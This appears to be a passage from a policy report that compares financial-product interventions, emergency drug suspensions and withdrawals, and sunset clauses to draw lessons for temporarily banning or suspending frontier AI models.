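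Cigno appealed on nine grounds and refined its argument about the text. Parliament had let ASIC restrict conduct "in relation to" a product, but only once harm had "resulted" from the product, and Cigno argued that the different wording had to reflect a difference in meaning. The point was reasonable, especially because ASIC's notice had attributed the harm to Cigno's charges. In *Cigno Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021), three judges of the Federal Court accepted that the lending model was not a financial product, but dismissed the appeal on 29 June 2021. They held that a result can follow from the circumstances in which a firm supplies a product, and that examining the loan alone would be "artificially narrow". They also found Justice Stewart's distinction between direct and indirect causes unhelpful, but this did not affect the outcome.

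These rulings make the power much more useful. The judges decided what ASIC was allowed to consider, but they did not test its evidence of harm because Cigno had not challenged ASIC's view of the harm.

Cigno's main argument would arise almost at once under an AI law. A model might be fairly harmless in a chat app but dangerous when another company connects it to software that lets it run commands and retry after each failure. The developer would blame the other company's software, while that company would say it had only passed instructions to the model. ASIC won because the judges read a consumer protection law generously, and courts elsewhere might not. An AI statute could avoid the dispute by stating that the trigger covers harm from a model combined with the tools and services that firms supply with it.

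The ruling on classes matters too, because the most capable model of its time may be the only one with a particular dangerous capability. A regulator could restrict every model that passes a certain hacking test, even if only one does so today, and the order would also cover the next model to pass. But officials could use a generally worded rule to single out one company they dislike.

### After the credit order lapsed

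The order expired in March 2021, while the appeal judges were still considering their decision. They ruled for ASIC in June, about three and a half months later. Consumer Action's *Consumer groups applaud Federal Court ruling to uphold ASIC intervention* welcomed the decision and noted that the order had expired. The litigation had taken 21 months, three months longer than the order's maximum first term, so the ruling could help ASIC only with future orders.

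By then Cigno already had a similar arrangement with another lender, BHF Solutions. Neither company had ever held an Australian credit licence, Investor Daily reported. ASIC took them to court, lost in June 2021, appealed the next month and eventually won. Since the first judgment came only three months after the order expired, Cigno had very probably changed partners while the order was still in force. The order had stopped the earlier arrangement, but ASIC had to return to ordinary litigation to pursue the new one.

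The lapse also removed the only rule that had stopped the original two-contract model. The ruling against ASIC in Teleloans still stood, so a lender that returned to that model could rely on the same exemption. ASIC could have asked the minister to extend the order, but it ended without an extension or a replacement.

### Speed and expiry compared

| | CoCos (Britain) | Mini-bonds (Britain) | Short-term credit (Australia) |
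|---|---|---|---|
| First public notice | 5 August 2014 | 26 November 2019 | 9 July 2019 |
| In force | 1 October 2014 | 1 January 2020 | 14 September 2019 |
| Days between | 57 | 36 | 67 |
| Expiry | 1 October 2015 | 31 December 2020 | March 2021 |
| What followed | Permanent rule the same day | Wider permanent rule the next day | No order in force |

The British power was faster to use, but by less than the freedom to skip consultation would suggest. ASIC consulted and had its order in force 67 days after announcing the idea, only ten days longer than the FCA took to restrict CoCos without consulting. The FCA used the time it saved to give firms notice. A regulator could drop most of that notice for an AI model on the developer's own computers, and skipping consultation would then matter much more. The table also omits the longest delays. The FCA had gone years without acting on warnings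 about LCF, and ASIC had known about two-contract loans since at least 2014.

The two laws also give regulators different incentives to write a permanent rule. The FCA's temporary rules end within a year and can't be repeated, so the FCA can keep a restriction only by consulting on a permanent one. It did this on time in both cases. ASIC can instead ask for an extension, which is less work than new legislation but depends on a minister. The minister can let the order lapse by doing nothing, or help to keep it in force for years.

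Neither law guarantees that permanent rules will be in place when a temporary measure expires. The FCA avoided a gap by proposing permanent rules early, in the first month of the CoCo restriction and the sixth month of the mini-bond ban. An AI law could require the regulator to announce, halfway through a ban, whether it intends to replace the ban with permanent rules.

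## Emergency suspension and withdrawal of medicines

Financial firms can launch a product without prior approval, but a drug company must first show a regulator that its medicine is safe and effective. A regulator that later suspends the medicine is reversing its own decision, and patients who take it have to stop or switch. Most frontier models have had no such approval but, as with medicines, many people may depend on one by the time anyone wants to suspend it.

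### Why withdrawal needs different evidence

Before a medicine is approved, the company must provide evidence from trials, and the regulator can refuse approval simply because that evidence is insufficient. These trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Meadows (2002) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically saw tests on several thousand people. Serious liver damage, then the leading single reason for withdrawing drugs, affects at most one user in every 5,000 to 10,000.

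If a harm affects one person in *n*, a trial needs about 3*n* people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The chance of missing it is then (1 − 1/*n*)^(3*n*), or about 5 per cent. For liver damage that affects between one person in 5,000 and one in 10,000, that means a trial of 15,000 to 30,000 people, and someone must still recognise that the drug was the cause.

The evidence for withdrawal comes mostly from patients who took the drug after it went on sale. Doctors report some of the bad reactions and miss or ignore others. A report has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway.

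The regulator also has to consider what patients would take instead. The antihistamine Seldane could cause fatal heart rhythms when combined with certain other drugs. According to Meadows, the FDA considered removing it but held back because that would have left only one allergy drug that didn't cause drowsiness. The FDA changed its decision after a safer equivalent, Allegra, arrived in 1997. For AI models, a substitute could instead weaken the case for a suspension, because attackers can switch to it as easily as everyone else.

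Sample size is less of a problem for AI than for medicines, since a tester can send a hosted model a million requests without endangering a million people. But attackers search for rare failures, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests does little to predict what they will find.

### The imminent-hazard power

The ordinary American procedure for withdrawing a drug's approval can take years. In 1962 Congress added an emergency power to the provision that governs it, 21 U.S.C. 355(e). If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend the approval immediately. The Secretary must then promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing on whether to withdraw the approval permanently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, generic copies are suspended along with the original.

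The FDA's commissioner can withdraw a drug through the ordinary procedure but has to persuade a cabinet member, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to suspend one in an emergency, because the Secretary can't delegate that decision.

At the hearing stage, one ground for permanent withdrawal is new clinical evidence that the drug "is not shown to be safe". The FDA has to show that the earlier proof of safety no longer holds, but it doesn't have to prove the drug dangerous. An AI regulator could not use this test unchanged, because a model that nobody approved has no earlier proof of safety to challenge.

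The suspension has no fixed end date, unlike an emergency ban on a newly identified illegal drug. It lasts until the proceedings end, so delay hurts the company more than the regulator.

The FDA has few other powers that work as fast as the Secretary's power to suspend a drug. In February 2026 a federal court in Louisiana, hearing a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, asked what the agency could do if it found a danger during its current review. FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) answered that the agency could issue no interim order apart from the Secretary's suspension. Adding a new warning to the label can take 90 days if the company resists, even without an appeal. To change a drug's special safety programme, the FDA can give the company 120 days to propose the change and then has up to 180 days to decide on it, though it may move faster. The brief said that,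 of the factors outside the FDA's control, the company's cooperation affects timing most.

### Phenformin, 1977

Phenformin was a pill for adults with diabetes who didn't depend on insulin. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market, but it was still on sale the following spring.

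*Forsham v. Califano* (Corcoran, 1977) sets out the events that followed. On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary, Joseph Califano, to declare an imminent hazard. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Its commissioner sent Califano an analysis in June and another in July. Califano suspended the drug on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

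He considered the likelihood and possible severity of harm during the ordinary proceedings, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, whether the proceedings would probably end in withdrawal, and whether anything milder would protect the public. The question about the probable outcome would be worth copying in an AI law, because it makes officials predict whether their emergency decision will be upheld after a full examination.

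FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 people a month. They expected the ordinary proceedings to take another six to 12 months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die. The range was wide, but even the lowest monthly estimate meant that people would die before the proceedings ended.

Califano gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments before sales stopped, and he arranged a limited supply for the few who needed phenformin. If use had stayed constant over those three months, the FDA's estimate would imply between 12 and 180 deaths from the delay.

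### The court case

Seven doctors and six patients sued on 29 August. On 21 October, two days before general sales were due to end, Judge Corcoran of the federal court in Washington refused to block the suspension.

The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard meant a crisis, and that officials could hardly claim a crisis after having the data for so long. The Senate's 1962 discussion of the power gave them some support, since it described the power as a measure for exceptional emergencies. Corcoran preferred a test from pesticide cases, which requires only that serious harm be substantially likely before the ordinary process can finish. He accepted the use of old data because, by the FDA's account, its staff had worked out the size of the risk only when they re-examined the data after the May hearing.

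This test makes emergency action easier to justify when the ordinary procedure is slow. A drug that kills a few people a month might not be an imminent hazard if the government could withdraw it in a week, but it is one if withdrawal takes a year. An AI law that used the same words would need an ordinary procedure for restricting models, because without one a court could not measure the delay.

The judge rejected the complaint that Califano had acted against phenformin while equally dangerous drugs stayed on sale. He also held that the power to suspend a drug immediately included the power to suspend it gradually and with exceptions. The statute allowed suspension before a formal hearing, and the judge noted that four of the 13 plaintiffs had already spoken at the public hearing in May.

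His ruling helps a regulator that has to begin with one product, but officials could also rely on it to restrict one of two equally dangerous models and leave the other on sale.

The court also did not decide whether the death estimates were right. The plaintiffs had not asked it to settle the medical dispute at that stage. Corcoran refused Califano's request to end the case without a trial, and acknowledged that the suspension might prove arbitrary if the plaintiffs later showed that the estimates were unfounded. The FDA's permanent withdrawal became final in November 1978, almost 16 months after the suspension and later than Califano had expected.

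### Why the power has hardly been used since

No Secretary appears to have suspended another drug in this way, partly because phenformin set a demanding standard. In 1984 the Health Research Group asked for the same action against two anti-inflammatory painkillers, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, which could cause fatal blood disorders. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that Secretary Margaret Heckler refused after seven months and asked for stronger labels instead.

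The petitioners put the death rate at 25.3 per million users, and the FDA adjusted it to 16. Heckler compared this with risks that the phenformin decision had treated as acceptable, such as 20 deaths per million from allergic reactions to penicillin. She put phenformin's rate at 60 to 1,000 per million. Her comparison was weak because it ignored benefits. Penicillin cures infections that can kill, whereas these painkillers had a dozen competing drugs and ranked relatively high among them for fatal reactions in the FDA's own analysis.

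The main reason is that companies usually leave the market when the FDA asks them to. Meadows reports that by 2002 they had agreed in every case except phenformin. A company that refuses risks lawsuits from injured patients and a public fight with the agency that must approve its next drug. The FDA can also make a request without the Secretary. In April 2020 it wrote to every maker of the heartburn drug ranitidine and asked them to withdraw it.

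Such requests are fast and rarely end in court, but the agency makes no formal finding that a judge could review, and the company can bargain over the terms. American officials have used the same approach with AI, as when they requested limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. However, an AI developer has less to fear from refusing if officials have no formal power to enforce the request and do not approve its future products.

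### How long withdrawals take

The largest study of the delays is *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016). They searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books for prescription medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected adverse reactions. For each medicine, they looked for the dates of its launch, the first published report of the reaction and its first withdrawal in any country.

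The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of the products took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Reports of harm came sooner after launch in later decades, but regulators and companies did not become consistently quicker to act on them.

The three-year figure probably understates the delay for newer drugs. A drug launched in 2000 could appear in the study only if it was withdrawn within about 14 years, so the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. The study also left out drugs that stayed on the market after an early safety concern, so it can't show how many false alarms regulators would have acted on if they had always suspended a drug after the first report.

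Regulators have often withdrawn drugs on evidence that would not have been good enough to approve them. Case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients, were the best evidence available for 71 per cent of the withdrawals. That share fell from 85 per cent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 per cent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contained only 26 drugs.

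Countries also disagreed about which drugs to remove. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in only one country. European countries withdrew 309 of the products and African countries withdrew 63. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the gap partly to weak monitoring and regulation in many African countries, so patients there were probably exposed to harmful drugs for longer.

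Even reported deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, companies or regulators withdrew 38 per cent within a year of the first reported death, but 47 per cent took more than two years. The researchers recommended considering early suspensions while investigations continued, which is the argument for a temporary power.

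A delay of three years would outlast most frontier models, so the question by then would be whether their replacements had the same fault.

### Makena and the 2022 reform

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 under accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold based on promising early evidence, on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit. The confirmatory study found no benefit. Outside advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020.

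The company, Covis, asked for a hearing, which was held two years later. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA snatches back accelerated approval for Covis' controversial preterm birth drug Makena*, the advisers now voted 14 to one for withdrawal, and Covis stopped opposing it the following March. The FDA issued its final decision in April 2023, 30 months after its proposal. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, this was more than four times the 207 days the FDA had taken to review the successful application.

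Covis argued that patients had no approved alternative and that the drug needed further study. It also had a commercial reason to delay. Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey* reports that Makena's sales fell from a peak of $387 million in 2017 to $122 million in 2019. Even at the 2019 rate, each extra month brought in about $10 million in sales.

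Makena's main fault was that it didn't work, which regulators find less urgent than a drug that kills. DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes the same pattern with two decongestants. The FDA acted quickly against phenylpropanolamine in 2000 after researchers linked it to strokes. Oral phenylephrine seems not to relieve congestion at all, but the FDA did not propose removing it until 2024, 17 years after two pharmacists petitioned the agency about the evidence.

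Congress changed the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals in December 2022, too late for the Makena case. The FDA must now explain a proposed withdrawal and offer the company a meeting and a chance to appeal in writing. It must also invite public comment, and consult outside advisers if the company asks and advisers haven't already considered the matter. Congress set no deadlines for these steps.

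The FDA first used its FDORA procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals on Pepaxto, a cancer drug that a follow-up trial had suggested might shorten patients' lives. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count 231 days from the FDA's notice to its final decision. The company had appealed by day 28 and met with the FDA on day 87. The FDA official who heard the appeal then took another 144 days to decide.

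The reform therefore sped up the company's part of the process more than the regulator's. Pepaxto was also an easy test, because advisers had already voted 14 to 2 against it and its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. An AI law that gives a developer 14 days to appeal should also give the regulator a deadline, especially if the model stays available while the appeal is pending.

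### Medicines that returned with conditions

Two American cases show how a suspension can end in something between a ban and full release. The makers of natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, suspended sales on 28 February 2005, three months after its approval, because two trial patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection and one of them had died.

Researchers then re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials. They confirmed three cases of the infection in all, a risk of roughly one in 1,000. With this estimate, the FDA could weigh the danger against the benefit, and in March 2006 advisers recommended the drug's return.

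Natalizumab went back on sale that summer, after 15 months away. Every prescriber, pharmacy, infusion centre and patient had to join a register. Patients were generally supposed to take it without other drugs that weaken the immune system, and doctors had to check them at three months, six months and then every six months. These conditions reduced the danger and tracked it, but hundreds more patients have since developed the infection. Many patients and their doctors have judged the drug worth that risk.

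Alosetron, or Lotronex, treated irritable bowel syndrome in women but could cut off the blood supply to the bowel. Meadows reports that the FDA offered to let GlaxoSmithKline keep supplying it to the most severely affected patients. The company instead withdrew the drug completely in November 2000, nine months after its approval. Patients for whom nothing else had worked campaigned for its return.

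The FDA allowed alosetron back on the market in June 2002, at a lower starting dose and only for women with severe symptoms after other treatments had failed. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, doctor and patient had to sign an agreement, and pharmacists were to fill only prescriptions that carried a special sticker. This scheme was weaker than natalizumab's because it relied on doctors to vouch for themselves.

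A developer could restore a suspended hacking function in a similar way, by limiting it to named security teams and logging and reviewing their use. The natalizumab register relied on people who could refuse to supply the drug. The developer of a hosted model can likewise refuse access because it controls the accounts, but it has no such control over downloaded weights.

### Elevidys and Ixchiq in 2025

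Elevidys is a single-dose gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its maker, Sarepta, disclosed in March 2025 that a teenage patient had died of liver failure. After a second such death in June, Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy to patients who could no longer walk. A man in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy also died, and on 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys.

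Sarepta refused the same day. It changed its mind on 21 July and paused shipments the following evening. On 28 July the FDA said supply could resume for patients who could still walk, and in November it limited the approval to those patients and required its most prominent warning.

The pause began four days after the FDA's request, which came four months after the company disclosed the first death. The request carried a legal threat because Elevidys is a biological product, and the FDA can suspend a biological licence itself, without the Secretary, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a danger to health. The pause could protect only future patients, since nobody can remove a gene therapy from the body, just as a regulator cannot recall downloaded model weights.

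Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. In spring 2025 several older people became seriously ill after receiving it, and some died. On 7 May the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) temporarily barred its use in people aged 65 and over while it reviewed the evidence. On 11 July, 65 days later, the committee recommended lifting the age limit and reserving the vaccine for people at significant risk of infection.

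The United States reached a different outcome. American authorities recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over on 9 May, and the FDA lifted it on 6 August with new warnings. After four more reports of serious illness, the FDA suspended the licence for everyone on 22 August.

Regulators can reasonably reach different decisions about the same vaccine when its benefits differ between places. The French island of Réunion had a large outbreak, so the vaccine could prevent many infections there, while most American users were travellers who might never encounter the virus. This argument would be less convincing for an AI model whose hacking ability was equally dangerous everywhere.

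EU medicines law makes quick, provisional action easier than the financial rules do, since those usually require a month's notice. A member state can suspend a medicine on its own territory if public health urgently requires it, and must tell the European Commission and the EMA by the next working day. For a medicine approved across the EU, the Commission can impose temporary measures while the EMA reviews the evidence, and must reach a final decision within six months. In an urgent review of a nationally approved medicine, the EMA's safety committee has 60 days to make its recommendation.

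### What AI has and what it lacks

Drug companies must promptly send the FDA reports of serious reactions that a drug's label doesn't mention, and doctors and patients can report to the agency directly. The agency can also search medical records held by its data partners. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026) describes a study of mifepristone that compares about 100,000 women who took it with a similar number who did not. The FDA expected results in mid-December 2026 and a finished report by March 2027.

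AI has no comparable system that covers ordinary use. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but a hacked company may never learn which model the attacker used. The developer of a hosted model can have a record of nearly every request and reply, which is more detail than drug regulators have about the use of medicines, though nobody has such records for downloaded weights. The developer could find out within hours how many accounts had used a dangerous function. A regulator could use a temporary power much faster if it could demand the developer's records as soon as it received a credible warning, with protection for users' privacy.

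A short suspension is also more useful for AI than for medicines, because an AI developer, unlike a drug company, may be able to repair its product for every user in a day.

The pressures on officials are different too. Drug regulators have traditionally had more to fear from approving a dangerous drug than from delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and the people a delayed drug would have saved usually can't. This encourages caution before approval. Once a drug is on sale, the patients who would lose it are just as easy to identify, and they can organise. Families affected by Duchenne objected strongly to the Elevidys pause. AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* reports that Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for biological products, was forced out of the agency twice over controversial decisions. His first departure came within days of the pause.

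An official who suspended a frontier model would probably face even more one-sided pressure. Businesses would complain within hours that their software had stopped working, while nobody could point to the attacks the suspension had prevented. If the official did nothing and an attack followed, it might be impossible to prove which model had helped. Waiting would therefore often be safest for the official, even with the power to act the same day.

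## What happens when temporary bans and laws expire

An official who hesitates to suspend a product might act sooner if the ban ended automatically. An end date helps only if temporary measures end on time, or if someone examines them properly before they continue. Some of the financial bans were renewed and some led to permanent rules, but Australia's credit order led to neither. Legislatures have much longer experience with end dates.

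A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers act to continue it. Lawmakers can repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, so the two differ only in what happens if lawmakers do nothing. This default matters a great deal because doing nothing is much easier than passing a bill.

### The argument for an end date

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) traces the argument for temporary laws to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time. Hamilton expected each new vote to make legislators reconsider the army in public and to give opponents a chance to warn the public.

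Gersen's argument for temporary laws is mostly about information. A legislature that decides in stages knows at least as much at the second stage as at the first, so it is more likely to reach the right policy when its first decision was partly a guess. The time between decisions also lets fear subside. People tend to overestimate new or vivid dangers, and politicians often can't refuse to respond. A temporary law lets them respond without committing the country for decades. Lobbyists also have a reason to be honest if they must return when the law is up for renewal, because legislators can punish them then for misleading claims.

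Gersen also warns that legislators may examine a measure less carefully because it is temporary. If so, they may also make poor use of better information when it arrives. If the first decision was probably right, an end date mainly adds the work of passing the law again and gives its opponents an easy chance to block it.

Lawyers often object that temporary laws make the law less predictable. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, which makes them more dependable in the long run. But Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that governments often design legal experiments too poorly to learn much from them. ESMA's study of its own bans, for example, had no control group.

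### The argument against

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that legislatures should normally prefer laws that last until someone repeals them, partly because expiry dates are lucrative for politicians. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why certain tax breaks were never made permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Repealing a permanent tax break takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature, but a temporary one ends unless Congress renews it, so the industry that benefits has to keep returning with campaign contributions and other favours.

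In theory, a temporary measure is worth much less to a lobby than a permanent one. Gersen supposes that a measure brings a lobby a benefit of *v* each year, and that the lobby values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent measure is then worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + …, or *v*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.95, that is 20*v*, 20 times as much as a one-year measure.

The same calculation gives a very different result for frontier models. Suppose a developer gains from a ban on a rival's model, but the gain halves every six months as newer models appear. A one-year ban would then give the developer 75 per cent of the value of a permanent one, so an end date would do little to reduce what it would spend on lobbying for the ban.

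Kysar also doubts that temporary laws produce good evidence, because people behave differently under a rule they expect to disappear. Taxpayers rush to use a temporary tax cut, while a firm may put off expensive changes if it expects an environmental rule to lapse. A developer under a 60-day ban might wait for it to end instead of repairing its filters, and reviewers would not learn whether repair was possible.

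Kysar responds to the concern about overreaction by saying that people often underreact to new dangers. Once a product is well established, people may see banning it as the new risk. This seems likely with frontier models because businesses quickly come to depend on them.

Kysar is less convincing on how easily lawmakers can correct a permanent law. Kysar's example is the American ban on travel by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed. An end date might well have forced that decision sooner.

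Kysar accepts that the objections are weaker in emergencies, because a crisis may have a clear end and lobbies may disband afterwards. Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that Kysar's argument works for tax law but Kysar applies it too broadly. A dangerous AI capability only partly fits the exception for emergencies. It can appear suddenly, but it may then spread to other models instead of going away.

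Gersen's account predicts that lawmakers will change or drop measures at the deadline because of what they have learned, while Kysar's predicts that they will renew most with little change, often at the last minute, and get something in return for renewal.

### What Congress did at its deadlines

The best evidence for Kysar's argument comes from temporary American tax breaks known as extenders. Congress has renewed most of them on the deadline or soon afterwards. It extended a research tax credit for about 30 years, usually one year at a time. When President Obama proposed making the credit permanent, Senate Republicans asked for an extension and improvements instead. However, five of the 21 extenders due to end in 2008 did expire.

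The extenders don't show that lawmakers would routinely renew a ban on an AI model. An industry that benefits from a tax break has to persuade Congress to renew it, but an industry that dislikes a ban only needs Congress to let it expire. The extenders would be a better guide if a rival developer gained from the ban and lobbied for it.

The American ban on certain assault weapons is closer to a product ban. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, which Kysar describes as a concession to libertarian concerns. The limit helped get the ban passed. Supporters proposed making the ban permanent, but it lapsed in 2004. The lapse doesn't show that Congress had studied the ban and found it useless, because the ban would have expired even if Congress had never looked at the evidence.

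After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and put a four-year limit on some of them. Gersen reports an especially intense debate over renewal. Congress extended the expiring powers by three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006. One of them, the business records power in Section 215, lapsed in 2020.

A larger surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expired for the first time on 12 June 2026. It makes American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The Senate blocked an extension in a procedural vote on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News,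 *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

Part of the dispute was about the power itself. Privacy groups want the government to get a warrant before it searches the collected messages for Americans' communications, and the deadline gave them leverage they would not have had over a permanent law. Hamilton hoped for this kind of public reconsideration. But the deadline also drew in unrelated disputes. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that could not pass, and DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026) describes a separate fight over who should run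 the intelligence agencies.

The lapse had little immediate effect because a special court approves the collection for a year at a time, and by law each approval stays valid for its full term even if Section 702 expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the court gave its latest approval in March, so collection can continue until about March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the power, but by mid-month lawmakers had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over.

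*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* helps explain this delay. It argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key lawmakers can accept the permanent law that returns without it. In the case of Section 702, surveillance stayed nearly the same at first, so lawmakers could put off the decision with little consequence. The drafters of an AI law should therefore decide what happens when a ban ends. If the model returns with no conditions, even officials who doubt the ban may feel they have to renew it.

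A law with broad support can still lapse if it has an end date. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It briefly expired during the 2025 government shutdown, even though the White House and industry groups both wanted a long renewal. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, reports that a stopgap spending bill extended it to 11 December 2026. Business groups are asking for another ten years, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

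The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul insists on adding a provision about speech to any long renewal. Kysar's theory explains this bargaining well but not the lapse, because it predicts that politicians will renew a law once they get what they want. If an AI ban needed a vote in Congress to continue, one committee chair could demand something unrelated in return.

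Deadlines also use up legislators' time. Kysar cites a study in which temporary laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 per cent of committee chairs. A legislature that voted every 60 days on each restricted model would either neglect other work or approve the renewals without reading them.

### Sunset reviews in the American states

Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, which closed government agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. By the early 1980s, 35 states had such laws. Kysar reports that most states later abandoned these broad reviews, which were expensive and of doubtful value. An early round of reviews in Colorado cost $212,000 and closed three small agencies, which saved $6,810.

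Recent studies are more favourable. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who used about 60 years of data to compare states that adopted sunset laws with states that had not. On average, adoption was associated with a rise in economic output per person of about 27 per cent, or $9,000, within ten years, though the gains tapered off after about five years. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes their methods as difference-in-differences, which compares how each group changed over time, and synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted mix of similar states.

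An effect of 27 per cent is too large to believe that agency reviews caused it. States that adopted sunset laws may have differed from the others in ways that made them grow faster. The average effect became much smaller when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match, and some groups of states showed negative effects. Only four states had laws that put end dates on individual rules, which are the closest equivalent to a product ban, and the evidence for those laws is weaker.

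*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective review method for reducing the amount of regulation. That suggests end dates remove some rules, but it doesn't show whether the states removed the right ones. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, interprets sunset reviews as a way for legislatures to gain influence over agencies. An agency could improve its chances of renewal by pleasing legislators, whether or not that helped the public.

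For AI policy, how the results of reviews change over time is more useful than the size of the economic effect. The first reviews seem to eliminate agencies of little value, and the remaining agencies then learn how to pass. A regulator that had to justify the same AI ban repeatedly might also learn to produce acceptable paperwork instead of looking for new evidence.

### Temporary bans on drugs

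American drug law includes a power closer to a temporary ban on an AI model. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(h), which the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States*, the government can temporarily place a substance under the strictest drug controls before finishing the ordinary procedure. It must give notice first, and the order can last two years, with a possible extension.

In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Banning a class makes it harder for chemists to evade the ban by slightly changing a molecule. The time limit applied only to the agency, so Congress could extend the controls, which it did repeatedly before making them permanent in 2025. By then they had been temporary for about seven years, more than three times the original limit.

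These extensions may have been justified, since fentanyl-related drugs can kill and were still dangerous after two years. But Kysar's theory would also predict a long series of extensions, and we can't tell from the outcome alone whether Congress reconsidered the evidence each time or found it easier to continue.

The agency had much less success in 2016 with kratom, a plant that people take for pain and other complaints. It announced plans for a temporary ban but withdrew them after strong public opposition. Many kratom users were willing to defend it publicly, while few people would defend a new variety of fentanyl.

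A popular AI model would resemble kratom in this respect. The strongest opposition could come before the ban started, especially if the regulator had to announce it in advance. It might correct a mistake by showing officials how people use the model and what they would lose. It might also stop a justified ban, since a model can have many satisfied users and still be unsafe. Two cases are too few to tell how often each outcome would occur.

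### Four ways to decide on renewal

Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish laws that expire automatically from laws whose expiry depends on a legislature's approval or objection. For a product ban, it also matters who decides on renewal and what they must show.

With automatic renewal, a ban continues unless someone stops it. This saves the regulator time and prevents accidental gaps, but the developer has to get the ban lifted, whereas a sunset clause should end it by default. Archbridge Institute recommends against automatic extensions because agencies respond to a deadline only if they might lose their powers. The state data can't isolate the effect of automatic extensions, but they would defeat the purpose of a temporary ban.

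The official who imposed a ban can renew it quickly and already knows the evidence, but people tend to defend their own earlier decisions. American presidents have continued some national emergencies every year for decades. ESMA relied largely on its original findings when it renewed its bans, though it exempted some safer products. Public comment may help a little. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) describes an order under which agencies can extend certain regulations as often as they consider appropriate, for up to five years each time, after inviting comments on costs and benefits. Officials must then listen to objections, but they still decide whether to keep their own regulation.

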